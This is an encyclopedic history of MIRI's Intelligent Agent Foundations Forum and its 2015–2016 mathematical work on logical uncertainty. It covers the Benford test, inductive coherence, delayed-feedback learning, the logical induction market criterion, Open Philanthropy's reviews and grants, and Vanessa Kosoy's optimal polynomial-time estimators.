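# The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum in 2016 and the road to logical induction

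## The forum and the problem of unproved statements

The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum (IAFF) was a small website for mathematical research on AI alignment, the problem of building machines that pursue the goals their developers intended. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, opened it to the public in 2015, and a broader site replaced it in 2018. Its contributors wrote about decision theory, machines that accept correction (corrigibility), and logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about statements whose truth is determined by logic or computation but which the reasoner has not worked out. In September 2016 MIRI published the group's best-known result, logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to such statements. Much of the groundwork had appeared on the forum during the previous year.

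### The forum, 2015 to 2018

Many of the early users came from a closed email group on decision theory or from LessWrong, a group blog. LaVictoire explained in *Welcome, new contributors!* (2015) that MIRI wanted a site that would support mathematical collaboration on these topics and that newcomers could find and join on their own. The forum ran privately for several months before MIRI launched it publicly on 18 March 2015. By then it already had a number of posts, including Paul Christiano's on stable self-improvement and Benya Fallenstein's on predictors that do not try to manipulate people.

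The forum's scope was deliberately narrow. LaVictoire listed decision theory, logical uncertainty, corrigibility, value learning and a few related problems as on topic. General machine learning, general mathematical logic, philosophy of mind, effective altruism and "non-technical philosophizing" were off topic unless a post applied them directly to a listed topic. Moderators could close discussions that went off topic. People without full membership could post only links to their own writing elsewhere. In the comments, established members pressed newcomers to turn informal arguments into fully specified models, so that someone could prove theorems about them.

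Those who posted in 2016 included Jessica Taylor, Scott Garrabrant and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen of MIRI, along with Stuart Armstrong, Vanessa Kosoy and Christiano. Taylor wrote in January about quantilizers, agents that choose at random among their better options instead of always taking the best one. Armstrong wrote about machines that build other machines to get around their restrictions, and about how a machine might learn human values. Kosoy posted on logical counterfactuals in January and on a problem in game theory in October. Benson-Tilsen also posted in October, setting out what a decision theory ought to achieve.

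MIRI's monthly newsletters each listed a few forum posts, and logical uncertainty was a recurring topic throughout 2016. The January issue listed a result on the "modified Demski prior", an algorithm described below. MIRI's *February 2016 Newsletter* (2016) listed "Thoughts on Logical Dutch Book Arguments" (a Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to whoever accepts it). The November issue listed a theorem about logical inductors. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, reprinted the January and November issues.

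In the same year, MIRI gave less attention to the forum's core subjects. That spring it announced a research programme on machine learning, to study how to specify goals and guard against errors in advanced systems inspired by neural networks. According to the newsletter that the Future of Life Institute reprinted, MIRI assigned half its team to the programme. The other half stayed with the older agenda, which MIRI called agent foundations.

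The AI Alignment Forum eventually replaced the IAFF, whose posts survive there. The EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry dates the new forum's beta version to 10 July 2018 and its official launch to 29 October 2018.

### Knowing the program and not the output

A person can read every line of a program and still not know what it will print. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) illustrates the problem with a box that holds a Rube Goldberg machine with one input chute and two output chutes. An observer may be unsure where a ball will come out because she does not know which machine is in the box, and probability theory handles that case well. She may also know exactly which machine it is but find it too complicated to trace in her head. She is then logically uncertain, and standard probability theory does not cover that kind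 of uncertainty.

Under the axioms of probability, a reasoner who is certain of the definition of pi and of ordinary arithmetic must also be certain of every digit of pi. Suppose the 10^100th decimal digit is 7. Any other digit would contradict what the reasoner is certain of, and a contradiction must have probability 0, so the reasoner must give 7 a probability of 1. If the digit is not 7, the same argument gives 7 a probability of 0. A sensible person with no means of computing the digit would give 7 a probability of 10 per cent, which the axioms rule out in both cases. Yuan (2016) used this digit in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* to introduce the problem to other mathematicians.

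One could relax the rules and let the reasoner ignore an implication until it has found the proof. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) points out that this leaves open what the probability should be before the proof is found, the only time anyone needs it. For example, an agent choosing between the sorting programs quicksort and mergesort for a particular set of data could run both and time them, but then it would have done the work it hoped to save. It knows that quicksort is usually faster, but it has no rule for turning that knowledge into a probability about this case. Soares and Fallenstein argued that any agent is in this position whenever it considers the consequences of a plan or the effects of running a piece of software, so a theory of reliable machine reasoning had to address the problem.

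MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) described two things a good reasoner should do. First, it should respect logical relations between statements before it can prove the statements themselves. For example, it should give "this program outputs an odd number" and "this program outputs an even number" probabilities that add up to at most 1, even if the program has never run. Second, it should learn from frequencies. If it sees that the digits of pi it can compute are evenly distributed, it should give a probability of about 10 per cent to a much later digit being 7. Garrabrant spent most of 2015 trying to find one algorithm that did both.

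### The Benford test

Garrabrant was then at the University of California, Los Angeles. According to his *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, he described an early proposal to Abram Demski in December 2013. He had thought of Demski as a clever regular at the local LessWrong meetup, but Demski turned out to be almost the only other person working on the same question. They started a workshop group in April 2014, soon gave up the proposal, and replaced it with a project that began with frequencies.

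Researchers needed a way to grade an algorithm that assigns probabilities to unproved statements. An algorithm that searches through all proofs will eventually give probability 1 to every statement that has a proof and 0 to every statement that has a refutation, so its final answer on a single statement doesn't show how well it guesses. Garrabrant (2015) proposed making the questions harder as the thinking time grows, in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a series of forum posts that began that May. For example, one can ask for the probability that a digit of pi has a particular value, choosing later and later digits that the algorithm never has time to compute, and check whether its answers converge to 1/10.

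His standard example used leading digits. Benford's law gives the frequency of a first digit d in many naturally occurring collections of numbers as log10(1 + 1/d), which is about 30.1 per cent for 1 and under 5 per cent for 9. The powers of 3 provably follow this law. The example used the sequence 3↑ⁿ3, whose first term is 3³ = 27 and whose second is 3²⁷, about 7.6 trillion. The third is a tower of 3s about 7.6 trillion levels high, each the exponent of the one below, and probably nobody will ever know its first digit. An algorithm passes the Benford test if, within a set time limit, its probability for "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1" tends to log10(2), about 0.30103, as n grows. The second post of *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* had used another fast-growing sequence, the Ackermann numbers, but every power of ten in it was an exception to the rule, so Garrabrant changed the example that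 August.

Anyone can pass the test by writing 0.30103 into the code. To rule that out, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) requires the right answer on every sequence that resembles the tosses of a biased coin. It calls a set of sentences an irreducible pattern with probability p if no program working within the time limit can pick out a subset in which the share of true sentences differs much from p. Among the first m sentences that a program of k bits selects, the share must stay within c·k·√(log log m)/√m of p, for some constant c. The bound comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far a run of real coin tosses deviates from its average. The leading digits of 3↑ⁿ3 very plausibly form such a pattern, but this is a conjecture.

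The first attempt, which imitated Solomonoff induction, failed. Solomonoff induction is a classical scheme that predicts data by weighing all programs that could have produced them, favouring the short ones. Garrabrant wrote up the attempt for *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* in June 2015 only because he found its failure surprising and instructive.

The algorithm that worked searches for a suitable reference class. To assign a probability to sentence number N, it tries each candidate 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. For each candidate, it considers pairs of short programs, X and Y, that both accept the sentence. It goes back through the earlier sentences that both programs accept, stops at the first one it lacks time to settle, and computes what share of the settled ones were true. The pair's score rises with the gap between that share and the candidate, the number of settled sentences, and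 the length of X. A longer Y reduces the effect of the gap. For each Y, the algorithm keeps the X with the lowest score, then picks the Y for which that score is highest. It outputs the candidate that makes this highest score smallest. In effect, a simple class of similar sentences supports the chosen probability, and no simple subdivision of that class contradicts it.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that this algorithm passes the general form of the test, though Garrabrant called it hacky and ugly. It learns only from sentences that can be proved or refuted, and they could not say whether its probabilities converge for the rest. It also does nothing to relate the probability of a sentence to the probability of its negation. A later idea from the Los Angeles group, *The Bayes Score Meliorizer*, raised hopes for a while but did little better.

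### Coherence in the limit, and a stronger demand

Demski had approached the problem differently. Logicians have studied probabilities on sentences since the 1950s, and they usually require coherence: every theorem gets probability 1, and when two sentences provably cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other holds is the sum of their separate probabilities. No program can compute a coherent assignment, since it would have to know every theorem. In 2012 Demski proposed an algorithm that keeps revising its probabilities so that they converge to coherent values, a property called limit coherence.

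His prior rests on a random process, and *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) describes a modified version. The process repeatedly draws a program at random, with short programs more likely than long ones, and reads its output as a list of sentences. It accepts the list if it is consistent with the axioms and everything accepted so far, and otherwise discards it. Repeated forever, this builds a theory that decides every sentence, and a sentence's probability is its chance of ending up in that theory. Because no algorithm can always determine whether a list is consistent, stage n of the computable version looks only for contradictions with proofs of length at most 2ⁿ.

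Such a guarantee is weak in practice. An algorithm could assign any probability to a claim about a computation until it had run the computation, then jump to 0 or 1, and still be coherent in the limit. Demski's scheme also ignores how often similar claims have turned out true, since it tests a list of sentences only for consistency. The Benford algorithm counts these frequencies but does not enforce consistency.

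In July 2015, at a MIRI summer programme, Garrabrant defined an intermediate target. He called it uniform coherence on the forum; MIRI later renamed it inductive coherence. It depends on a notion of speed. Computer scientists count a procedure as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. With n = 100, a procedure that takes n³ steps needs a million, and one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs a number with 31 digits. Now take a sequence of sentences that a fast program can write out, and at stage n look at the probability of the nth sentence. Inductive coherence has three conditions:

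- the probability of a contradiction tends to 0;
- if each sentence in the sequence provably implies the next, the probabilities converge;
- given three such sequences, where for every n the axioms prove that exactly one of the three nth sentences is true (without necessarily settling which), the three probabilities tend to a sum of 1.

The third condition is the most important. If a fast program can list theorems, their probabilities must approach 1 as fast as the program lists them, even when the shortest proofs grow too quickly for anyone to find them in time. If a fast program can list pairs of equivalent sentences, the two probabilities in each pair must converge. The condition governs the stage at which this happens, but the computation within a single stage may still take exponential time or worse.

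Fallenstein showed that the modified Demski prior meets the target. Garrabrant's *History* places this "a couple months later", but the forum post is dated 23 August 2015, so he probably remembered the interval as longer than it was. The prior works because some short program writes out the whole list of theorems in question, and with enough random draws, that program almost certainly turns up early. Its list contains only theorems, so nothing consistent with the axioms can contradict it, and a deep enough search for contradictions removes any earlier list that conflicts with it. From then on, each new theorem enters with the list, without a separate proof.

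The 10^100th digit of pi remained a problem. Garrabrant and colleagues ended *Inductive Coherence* by admitting that they had no reason to expect an inductively coherent algorithm to assign a 10 per cent probability to that digit being a 7.

### Sleeping experts and slow feedback

Work on frequencies had meanwhile moved to a cleaner method. At a Berkeley seminar in November 2015, Garrabrant presented an algorithm that uses "sleeping experts" to pass the Benford test. It combines many forecasting programs, each of which may abstain on any day. A program that predicts leading digits well can therefore forecast only those, with no penalty for abstaining on everything else. In December he devised a stronger version of the test, intended to be closer to limit coherence, and the algorithm failed it. He got around this problem in January 2016 using a lemma that Taylor had proved for another purpose.

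The resulting paper, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (2016), by Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, treats the prediction of large computations as a learning problem in which the answers arrive later and later. Forecasters are usually judged by regret, which is their total loss minus that of the best rival, and the paper shows how this measure fails when delays are long. Suppose forecasters must predict one fair coin once before seeing how it lands, a second ten times, a third a hundred times and a fourth a thousand times. The right prediction is always one half, which under squared error loses a quarter of a point each time. If the first three coins land tails, a "gambler" who always predicts heads with certainty has lost 111 points, while an honest forecaster who always says one half has lost about 28. If the fourth lands heads, the gambler's loss stays at 111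 and the honest forecaster's rises to about 278. The lead keeps changing because each new coin counts for more than all the earlier ones together. If one gambler always predicts heads and another always predicts tails, no forecaster can bring its average regret down to zero.

Their algorithm, EvOp, removes the gambler's advantage. It compares two forecasters only on predictions where they clearly disagree. After counting one prediction, it skips any others made before that prediction's result was known, so each coin counts once, however many times it repeats. EvOp copies the forecaster whose worst comparison with any rival is the least bad. On any subsequence where one of the available forecasters is optimal, EvOp's predictions converge to that forecaster's.

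EvOp can be slow to converge. The paper says that calling its bounds on the waiting time "weak" is an understatement, and where some of the computations never finish, the bounds give no limit at all. The theorem guarantees nothing if every available forecaster is good but not optimal. It also applies to random sequences, whereas the digits of pi are fixed, and the paper has no satisfactory definition of what it means for a fixed sequence to look random to polynomial-time forecasters. Nor does the paper see any reason to expect that EvOp's probabilities for "this computation will halt and output 1" and for its negation would add up to 1.

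MIRI announced the two papers together on 21 April 2016 and called them perhaps its most significant results of the past year. Each paper met one of the two goals, using methods that did not help with the other. MIRI ended the announcement by asking whether a single algorithm could meet both. Readers of the forum had no way of knowing that Garrabrant had been working since February on an answer based on betting.

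## Logical induction: beliefs that no efficient bettor can exploit

Garrabrant had the idea in February 2016, while walking to work. He had spent about ten months looking for one algorithm that would both pass the Benford test and converge to coherent probabilities, and he now saw both goals as cases of a single property. The property is that no gambler with finite starting wealth can win without limit by betting whenever they like, with the algorithm's probabilities as prices. If the algorithm fails the Benford test, or if its probabilities are not coherent in the limit, some gambler can win in this way, so an algorithm with the property would meet both goals.

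It was not obvious that any algorithm could do this, because the gamblers see the prices before they bet and the prices have to take the bets into account. According to the *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, Taylor pointed out that the problem could be avoided by admitting only gamblers whose bets vary continuously with the prices. MIRI had used continuity similarly in its work on reflective oracles, a construction for programs that reason about one another. That same day, she and Garrabrant showed that a market can set prices that no continuous gambler can exploit, and that continuous gamblers are enough to enforce both goals. Garrabrant dates the substance of the theory to that day. The first version already had nearly all the properties in the final paper, and the next six months went into cleaning it up.

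For much of that time MIRI was unsure whether to make the result public. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker then evaluating MIRI's research, agreed to keep it confidential. MIRI presented it in person to two people, the programme officer Daniel Dewey and Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) reprints an email from the evaluation that lists it only as a "secret result". The slides *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), dated 6 August, still used the name "Garrabrant inductor". The full paper followed in September.

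### Prices, traders and exploitation

The paper describes a market that runs day by day, defined formally as a computable sequence of price lists P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. Each list gives every sentence a rational price between 0 and 1, which doubles as a probability. If Pₙ gives a sentence 0.75, then on day n the reasoner considers it 75 per cent likely and will buy or sell shares in it at 75 cents. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A deductive process runs alongside the market and adds newly proved statements to a list each day. In the paper's standard example, the list on day n, written Dₙ, holds every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

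A trader is a sequence of strategies, one for each day. A strategy is a formula that determines how many shares to buy or sell from the price history, including the current day's prices. The formula can combine prices and rational numbers using addition, multiplication, maximums and division by values that are always at least 1, so the order changes continuously with the prices. A trader is efficient if some program writes out its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

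Some sentences take a long time to settle and others never do, so the definition uses "worlds" to value shares in the meantime. A world labels every sentence true or false in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not", and it remains open on day n if it labels everything in Dₙ true. The trader's cash and shares have a value in each open world. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken across all days and all worlds open on each day, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a logical inductor over a deductive process if no efficient trader exploits it.

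Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day risks another 50 cents each day until the sentence appears in the list. After that, each purchase is certain to earn 50 cents. The trader's gains keep growing while its possible losses stay bounded, so it exploits the market.

A trader can exploit prices that get frequencies wrong in the same way. Suppose 10 per cent of the statements in a sequence are true, there is no quick way to tell which, and the market prices each one at 20 cents. A trader sells one share, waits for the deductive process to settle the statement, then sells the next. Each sale brings in 20 cents and costs the trader $1 if the statement is true, so the trader gains 10 cents per sale on average, or about $100 over 1,000 sales. The trader has to wait because the deductive process might not yet have ruled out that every unsettled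 sale will lose, so if those sales kept piling up, the possible losses would have no limit.

A trader can also profit from sentences that the axioms never decide. Let A and B be two such sentences, and suppose the axioms prove "A or B". Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5. Once "A or B" enters the list, every open world values the shares at $10 or more. The trader makes at least $5 without any opinion about A or B, because the two prices added up to less than $1. Bets of this kind enforce logical consistency, and bets like the seller's enforce frequencies, so a single criterion can cover what had needed two papers in April.

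### How the algorithm sets its prices

If a trader buys a share in a sentence whenever its price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise, no price clears the market, because the trader always wants to trade. This strategy can even be sensible if the sentence refers to its own price, as in "my price today is below 50 cents". Buyers profit whenever the price is below 50 cents, because the sentence is then true, and sellers profit otherwise. The market can clear if the trader changes its order gradually, buying one share at 49 cents or less, selling one at 51 cents or more, and shifting steadily from one to the other in between. The clearing price is then exactly 50 cents, where the trader does nothing.

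The algorithm begins by listing all efficient traders. It pairs every possible program with every possible polynomial and stops the program if it runs longer than the polynomial allows, so the list includes every efficient trader and no slow ones.

Next the algorithm limits what each trader can lose. Under a budget of b dollars, it scales down any trade that could push the trader's losses past b in some open world, and it stops the trader once the losses reach b. How much a successful trader will need to risk isn't known in advance, so the algorithm runs a copy of every trader under every whole-number budget. It then adds up all the copies' orders, weighting trader number k with budget b by 2^−(k+b) and leaving trader k out until day k. Garrabrant and colleagues call the total the "trading firm". The weights shrink so fast that the firm can never lose more than $2.

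It remains to find prices at which the firm makes almost nothing. We can start with any trial prices for the sentences the firm might trade. We then raise each price by the number of shares the firm would buy, or lower it by the number it would sell, keeping every price between 0 and 1. The adjusted prices vary continuously with the trial prices because the firm's orders do. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a solid cube to itself, in any finite number of dimensions, leaves at least one point where it is, so the adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys a share only if its price is already $1 and sells one only if its price is already zero, and neither trade can make money in any world.

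The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so the algorithm searches through lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the firm gains at most 2^−n dollars on day n in any world. The firm's total gains therefore never exceed $1. If some efficient trader exploited the market, one of its budgeted copies would too, and a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited winnings would go to the firm. The firm's winnings are limited, so no such trader exists.

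The same sums cap each copy's winnings. The firm ends up with less than $1 and its other members can lose at most $2 between them, so trader k with budget b must win less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For a budget of $5, the cap is $98,304 for trader number 10 and about 10^32 dollars for trader number 100. The criterion requires only that the cap be finite, and a market can misprice a pattern for a very long time before the trader that has detected it comes close to the cap.

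### Properties that follow

Most of the proofs assume that a market lacks some property and then construct a trader who would profit as a result. Suppose the price of a sentence kept swinging below 40 cents and above 60 cents. A trader who bought one share at the bottom of each swing and sold it at the top would make at least 20 cents each time, forever, while risking less than a dollar. Every price in a logical inductor must therefore converge. Similar traders force the limiting prices to obey the laws of probability, a property called limit coherence.

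If a fast program can write out a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to $1, even if its proof will not turn up for an astronomically long time. The paper calls this property timely learning. If the price fell below 95 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy one underpriced share, hold it until the proof arrived, collect at least 5 cents of profit and only then buy another. The profits would add up without limit, however long the waits became. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G.H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting new ones before anyone had a proof.

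Inductive coherence, the target of one of the April papers, already required this much of lists of theorems. The new criterion also handles statements that look random. Call a sequence pseudorandom with frequency p if no fast rule, even one that uses the market's prices, picks out a subsequence in which the share of true statements differs from p. On such a sequence, the price of the nth statement on day n tends to p. If distant digits of pi are this hard to predict, a logical inductor eventually gives each claim "this digit is a 7" a probability of about 10 per cent. Its probabilities for the ten possible digits also eventually add up to about 1, and no earlier algorithm had achieved both.

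Calibration is guaranteed only under a condition. Among the statements that a logical inductor prices near 80 per cent, the share of true ones tends to about 80 per cent if it converges, but it may not converge. In the paper's example, which resembles the repeated coins, a single unpredictable digit of pi determines the truth of a whole block of statements, and each block is ten times as long as the last. The right price is 50 cents throughout, yet after each large block the overall share of true statements is far above or below half.

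A logical inductor never becomes certain of a sentence that the axioms leave open. The limiting probability of any sentence the axioms do not refute is at least C × 2^−κ, where κ is the length of the shortest program that prints the sentence and C is a fixed positive constant. One can therefore add new axioms later and get sensible conditional probabilities. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell in every case whether a program will eventually halt. But given a quickly generated list of programs that never halt, a logical inductor's probability that the nth will halt within f(n) steps tends to zero for any computable function f, however fast it grows.

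The paper's most unusual results concern a market's prices for claims about its own prices. The price of the sentence "my price on day n is below 50 cents" tends to 50 cents. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* explains this with an example. A friend with a brain scanner asks how likely you think it is that, at ten tomorrow morning, you will give this very claim a probability below 80 per cent. Being confident in the claim makes it false and doubting it makes it true, so your probability gets pushed towards 80 per cent, until you can no longer tell which side of that figure the scanner will show.

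Logical inductors also trust their future beliefs. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently strong consistent formal system cannot prove, for every sentence, that if it proves the sentence then the sentence is true. Logical inductors have a probabilistic substitute. Roughly, if today's prices are conditioned on a sentence's later price exceeding p, today's price for that sentence becomes at least about p. Applied exactly, this rule fails for the sentence "my later price will be below p", because the condition makes the sentence false. The theorem therefore makes the condition take effect gradually over a narrow band of prices around p. As before, the remedy is that nothing, including the market itself, can depend on infinitely precise knowledge of a price.

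### What the guarantees leave out

Garrabrant and colleagues described their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses brute-force search to find both the prices and the growing set of traders that bet against them. The researchers did not work out its running time, which depends on the order in which one lists traders and rational numbers. They compared the algorithm to Solomonoff induction, an ideal that nobody can run but that has influenced practical methods, and hoped theirs would influence practical methods too.

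The guarantees also hold only in the limit, and a better algorithm could not fully fix that. Suppose someone could compute, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. Then a program could decide whether any given sentence is a theorem. It would search for a proof and, at the same time, for a margin and a day past the deadline on which the price was outside that margin. Every theorem has a proof, and every other sentence has a final price below $1, so one of the searches would always succeed. But no program can decide this question for a theory that can describe computation, so no logical inductor over such a theory has computable deadlines. A user therefore can't tell from the guarantees alone whether a price has settled by a particular day.

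Users cannot direct the algorithm to a particular question. A mathematician interested in Goldbach's conjecture would work on related problems, but the algorithm has no way to select which problems to work on. There is also no guarantee that it reasons well from false premises. Before the proof of Fermat's last theorem, mathematicians could sensibly discuss what would follow if it were false. A logical inductor may have reasonable conditional prices for such a case while the proof is still far off, but nobody has proved that it must. This matters for decision theory because an agent comparing its options has to consider what would happen if its own program produced an output that it will not in fact produce.

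### Later work on the criterion

Little in the definition depends on polynomial time. The same construction with linear-time traders gives a market that runs faster but detects fewer patterns. The algorithm can also predict sentences about things outside mathematics, such as the pixels of a webcam image, or a mixture of these and theorems.

Later work on the forum examined which final probabilities a logical inductor can have, using Garrabrant's universal inductors, a variant defined on infinite strings of bits. For any probability distribution over such strings, any margin of error and any finite set of events that each depend on only finitely many bits, some inductor's final prices match the distribution on those events to within the margin. The proof adds one very well-funded trader, who buys whenever the price of one of these events is below its probability under the distribution and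 sells whenever it is above. This apparently gave the first logical inductor whose final probability for a particular undecidable sentence was known in advance. The match can fail even for a single event if that event depends on infinitely many bits. For example, a distribution might put all its weight on one sufficiently uncomputable string, to which every inductor assigns a final probability of zero. The criterion therefore constrains how prices relate to one another much more than it constrains the final price of any one undecidable sentence.

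Demski has since argued that the paper stressed the wrong version of the criterion. As written, it applies to one deductive process at a time, so someone who knew the process in advance could tailor an algorithm to it, using foreknowledge rather than induction. Demski would require an algorithm to meet the criterion for every deductive process, as the paper's own construction does. He made this point while discussing the result that a trader could exploit a market that posted its final, perfected prices on the first day and never changed them. He found the result puzzling but far from a reason to abandon the criterion. A looser criterion would allow constant prices, and as he remembers an unpublished proof, mostly by Sam Eisenstat, the two criteria are equivalent if an algorithm must succeed on every deductive process.

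### The Open Philanthropy reviews

While logical induction was still confidential, outsiders were assessing the work that led to it. Open Philanthropy had recruited four of its own technical advisers and eight academics as reviewers, and it published reviews of three papers. Two were the April papers on logical uncertainty. In the third, Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar made a theorem-proving program reason about proofs in its own logic. Open Philanthropy called the reviewed work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the Fallenstein and Kumar paper as a notable exception. It likened the total output to what a bright graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. Its advisers also agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

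In the individual reviews, one adviser objected that inductive coherence had little to do with safety, because a system could satisfy it and still be certain of something it had not proved, as long as more computing time would eventually correct the error. The same objection applies to logical induction. An outside reviewer found gaps in the central proof of the paper on delayed feedback, though they looked repairable, and asked why a standard forecasting method would not be enough. Another thought the paper's setting was too general to produce useful theory or practice.

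Soares accepted much of this. He called the disputed proof "a bit lax", and Taylor posted clarifications. Soares answered that the standard method fails on the paper's example of the repeated coins, which was constructed for that purpose. He agreed that neither April paper was compelling alone, but MIRI was interested in the clash between their methods because the attempt to reconcile them had produced logical induction. Soares traced the remaining disagreement to two of his own views, which reviews of three mathematical papers could not settle: that aligning smarter-than-human AI would be very hard without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and that basic research could change which kind of AI came first.

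Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, having decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. MIRI (2016) announced the grant on 6 September as its largest to date. Bloggers soon wrote about the new paper, though one sceptic remarked that these bloggers were already close to MIRI.

A more independent endorsement came the next year. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) announced a grant of $3.75 million over three years and gave as a main reason a very positive review of logical induction by an unnamed machine-learning researcher. The reviewer had an outstanding reputation in the field and an interest in AI safety, and Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody comparable who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of the research, based on its advisers' opinions on balance,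 but it now saw a much stronger case that the work had a real chance of proving extremely valuable.

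## Vanessa Kosoy's optimal estimators and other early posts

While Garrabrant worked on prices for sentences, Vanessa Kosoy developed a theory of logical uncertainty that started from average-case complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are on typical inputs instead of the worst ones. Her theory used neither formal sentences nor betting markets.

The fullest account is in Kosoy's *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016), which opens with a wager. A car passes with the number plate 7614829, and a friend offers you odds of 10 to 1 that the number is composite. You can't factor it in your head, but you know that about one number in 16 of that size is prime, and you can check that this one is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. That raises the chance that it is prime to a little over 20 per cent. The bet breaks even at 9 per cent, so you take it. (You lose, because the number is 271 × 28,099.)

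Kosoy doubted that such reasoning extends to every sentence of a formal language. A direct test of the number would settle the wager in a known amount of time, but nobody knows how long it would take to find out whether there is an odd perfect number (one equal to the sum of its smaller divisors). The standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor disprove some statements about infinite sets. She therefore worked with families of definite questions, drawn at random.

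### What makes an estimator optimal

A distributional estimation problem consists of a function f, which gives the correct answer to each question x, and a probability distribution over questions for each problem size k. The answers can be any numbers within fixed bounds. For yes-or-no questions they are 1 and 0, and an estimate can serve as a probability. A polynomial-time algorithm P is an optimal estimator if, for every polynomial-time rival Q,

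E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε(k),

where E is the average over questions of size k and ε(k) is negligible, meaning that it eventually shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² or any other fixed power. The definition needs this slack because a rival can always store the answers to finitely many questions. Squared error suits the purpose because it rewards honest forecasts: if 30 per cent of indistinguishable cases are true, the forecast with the lowest average error is 0.3.

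One example is the problem of deciding whether a given number is a square modulo N, where N is the product of two large secret primes. A number is a square modulo N if some perfect square leaves it as the remainder when divided by N. A quick calculation called the Jacobi symbol rules out half the candidates without using the primes. For N = 21 it leaves 1, 4, 5, 16, 17 and 20, of which 1, 4 and 16 are squares. The remaining candidates always split evenly between squares and non-squares, and anyone who knows the primes can easily sort them. Cryptographers assume that no fast algorithm without the primes does appreciably better than guessing. If they are right, the optimal estimate for each remaining candidate is 1/2, even though whether it is a square is already determined. The squared error of this estimate is always 1/4, and no fast algorithm has an average squared error that is lower by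 more than a negligible amount.

Kosoy proved a result of this kind for one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Such a function can hide a bit of its input so well that no fast algorithm, given the output, guesses the bit correctly noticeably more than half the time. Suppose a fast rival algorithm had an average squared error of 0.24. One could toss a coin that lands heads with the probability the rival gives, then guess 1 on heads and 0 on tails. The guess would be wrong at most √0.24 of the time, or about 49 per cent, and this small advantage over chance would contradict the assumption that the bit is hidden.

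### From the first posts to the paper

Kosoy first called these algorithms "optimal predictors". The series was under way by 30 September 2015, when Kosoy's *Improved error space for universal optimal predictor schemes* (2015) showed that predictors exist even when less slack is allowed. Another post, *Predictor schemes with logarithmic advice*, extended the theory from yes-or-no questions to numerical ones. In December 2015 she applied predictors to causal decision theory, in which an agent compares what its possible actions would cause. In March 2016 she turned to reflection, in which computations have access to predictors of one another.

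Classical time hierarchy theorems show that programs with a sufficiently longer time limit can solve more problems exactly. That spring, *Time hierarchy theorems for distributional estimation problems* asked whether there is also a problem on which some slower estimator beats every faster one by a fixed margin. The post left the question open but described a possible obstacle, an oracle (an imaginary black box) that estimates how likely a randomised program is to accept its input, even if the program consults the oracle. If such an oracle exists, there is no hierarchy of this kind for programs that use it, so no proof that works equally well with any oracle could show that a hierarchy exists.

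The August paper contains the main existence theorems, which rely on advice strings, extra information that an algorithm receives for each problem size. The string is the same for every question of that size and may be uncomputable. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) compares such algorithms to programs with infinitely long source code. Kosoy suggested thinking of them as fast programs that depend on slow preparation, at least where the advice is computable.

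Every distributional estimation problem has an optimal estimator if the estimator is given advice whose length grows as the logarithm of the problem size and the time limit. The advice is the best program of the permitted length, and the estimator runs it. The difficulty was choosing a form of slack that covers whatever a rival gains from polynomially more time. Kosoy in effect averages the slack over time limits. If the squared error starts at 0.25, repeatedly squaring the time limit can lower it by 0.01 or more at most 25 times, so most increases reduce the error only a little. Averaging gives a weaker guarantee than the negligible slack in the inequality above, and at some time limits the estimator may still do much worse than a slower rival.

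A problem needs no advice if a fast program can generate random questions together with estimates of their answers that are right on average. The squares problem meets this condition because whoever picks the primes can work out the answers. The estimator tests every program up to a certain length on a set of such examples, then uses the one with the lowest squared error to estimate the answer to the new question. With a limit of 20 bits, it tests about two million programs on 160,000 examples.

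Other problems have no optimal estimator without advice. Suppose there is only one yes-or-no question for each size, such as whether the kth program ever halts. One bit of advice per size is enough to store the answer. Without advice, an optimal estimator would have to do about as well as an estimator that always outputs yes and one that always outputs no, so at every size it would nearly match whichever was right. It would then solve the halting problem for all but finitely many programs, which is impossible.

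### Estimators and logical inductors

A logical inductor assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language, including those the axioms don't decide. An optimal estimator handles one family of questions, each with a correct answer, and needs a probability distribution over those questions. But it runs in polynomial time once it has its advice.

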